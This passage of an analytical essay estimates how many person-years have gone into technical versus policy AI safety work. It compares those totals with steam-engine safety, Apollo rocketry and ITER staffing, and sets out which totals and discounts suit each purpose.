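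This argument justifies counting only a small part of the non-technical total as technical research. Assuming steady growth, the tables contain 266 non-technical person-years before 2021 and 922 since. Counting all of the earlier work as technical research would raise the technical share from 55 to 65 per cent. The later work came too late to shape the agendas of the 2010s, and much of it consists of writing, applying or campaigning for rules.

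Some work is also hard to classify as technical or policy, especially that of the 100 model testers at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their classification affects the cumulative total less than the headcount, because McAleese dates all three groups from 2023. Assuming steady growth, they have contributed only 100 person-years, and counting them as non-technical lowers the technical share from 55 to 51 per cent. This uncertainty is a reason to give a range, but calling the whole total technical implies a share of 100 per cent, far above either figure.

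The best argument against adjusting is that totals for other projects often include management, support and enforcement. The essay's figures for steam-engine safety, which Claude also estimated, are these:

| Work on steam-engine safety | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Early inventors, safety part only | 100 to 300 |
| Thermodynamics | 500 to 1,200 |
| Safety research and codes | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Boiler inspectors | 10,000 to 20,000 |

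Inspectors account for more than two thirds of the total. They applied rules and checked other people's boilers, so their closest counterparts in AI are auditors and regulators, some of whom McAleese counts as non-technical. Leaving policy staff out of the AI total while counting inspectors in the boiler total makes AI safety look too small.

| What is compared, using steady growth for AI | AI safety as a share of steam-engine safety |
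|---|---|
| All AI safety work with all steam safety work | 9 to 21% |
| Technical AI safety with steam safety without inspectors | 15 to 55% |
| Technical AI safety with all steam safety work | 5 to 11% |
| All AI safety work with steam safety without inspectors | 28 to 101% |

The top two rows are fair comparisons, and they give different answers because enforcement makes up a larger share of the steam total. The bottom two are mismatched. The last one implies that AI safety might already have matched all the research that made steam engines safe, which neither fair comparison supports. Even the research figure for steam engines includes drafting safety codes, which would count as policy work in AI.

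Counting policy work makes little difference to the comparison with Apollo. The essay gives 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years for all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, without separating safety from the rest, and AI safety comes to less than 0.1% of that with or without policy work. The essay also places AI safety on a timeline of rocketry, which had taken 3,600 person-years by about 1945, 10,000 by 1950 and 27,000 by about 1954. Because rocketry was growing so fast, even a sevenfold error in the AI safety total moves the matching date by only nine years.

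Headcounts raise the same problem. A reader of the 2025 post suggested comparing AI safety with work on climate change, but another objected that most "green jobs" are not research. McAleese instead offered comparisons with scientific projects, using figures from ChatGPT. ITER, the international fusion experiment, has about 2,000 engineers and scientists among roughly 5,000 staff. The 604 technical safety workers are 30 per cent of ITER's engineers and scientists, and all 1,104 safety workers are 22 per cent of its total staff. Comparing all 1,104 with only ITER's engineers and scientists gives 55 per cent, which makes AI safety look much larger relative to ITER than it is.

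### Why one discount does not fit every year

The non-technical share of McAleese's totals rose from 25 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2025, so a discount based on one year gives the wrong number of technical workers for the other. Taking 45 per cent off the 2022 total of 400 people leaves 220 technical workers, but McAleese counted about 300. Taking 25 per cent off the 2025 total of 1,100 leaves 825 instead of about 600. The right discount may be uncertain even for a single year. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* uses three methods that put the technical share at 56 to 85 per cent, so a total of 400 could include anywhere from 224 to 340 technical workers.

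The early years need a different treatment again. Dividing the steady-growth totals by period gives these figures:

| Period | Technical person-years | Non-technical person-years | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 99 | 12 | 90% |
| 2015 to 2021 | 288 | 254 | 53% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 1,042 | 922 | 53% |

The 90 per cent figure for the years up to 2015 is almost certainly wrong. McAleese's technical table includes MIRI from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, although MIRI mostly did outreach until 2013 and the institute mostly did philosophy and strategy. Together with DeepMind, they account for nearly all of the 99 person-years. The technical work on record comes to about 24 person-years, plus whatever MIRI's new researchers did in 2014, even if Yudkowsky spent all his time on technical work from 2000 to the end of 2014. He would then account for 15 of the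 24, the institute's two technical researchers for about seven, and MIRI's 2013 workshops for one and a half.

If the total of 111 person-years for that period is about right, the technical share was closer to a quarter than to 90 per cent. Discounting the total by a flat 45 per cent would leave 61 technical person-years, more than twice what the record supports. The technical share then rose to about 70 per cent of spending in 2015 and 2016, so the discount should have shrunk as funding grew.

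The 2026 dataset also shows the change in what people worked on, but its categories cannot be used to work out how much to subtract from a total to leave only technical research. "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6 per cent in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. "Foundations and strategy" includes mathematical work on ideal agents and research on how machines could learn human values, which both count as technical research here, so subtracting the whole category from an early total would remove technical work. Governance is a separate category, so subtracting only "foundations and strategy" from a recent total would leave nearly all the policy work in.

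Errors in the early years have little effect on a cumulative total, because so few people worked in the field then. For example, reclassifying 75 person-years before 2015 from technical to non-technical lowers the technical share for the whole period from 55 to 52 per cent. But the same errors matter a great deal in an account of the field in 2012.

### Which total to use

The right total depends on what the writer wants to compare it with.

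| Purpose | Total to use |
|---|---|
| Comparing safety researchers with capabilities researchers | Technical headcount for the same year |
| Judging how much research has gone into the technical problem | Technical person-years, with each year's own share |
| Comparing AI safety with a whole project such as Apollo | Technical and non-technical work together, plus support staff |
| Judging how neglected AI risk is as a whole | Technical and non-technical work together |
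| Deciding which kind of work needs the next person | Separate headcounts for each kind |
| Measuring growth | One kind of work, from the same list and growth model in both years |

A defensible range for technical research up to 2025 is 1,400 to 2,800 person-years. The lower end assumes steady growth and that no one was missed. The upper end allows for roughly 900 person-years of uncounted work on top of the 1,900 from estimates made at the time. The range leaves out most academics who work on related problems for other reasons. A comparison with another project that includes them should count that project's people by the same rule.

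Sometimes readers cannot tell from the source whether its total includes policy work, as with the essay's 3,600 to 27,000. If it does not, applying the 45 per cent discount would make the technical figure too low. It is safer to quote the total as "AI safety work, possibly including policy" and to add that the technical part would be 2,000 to 15,500 if policy work is included.
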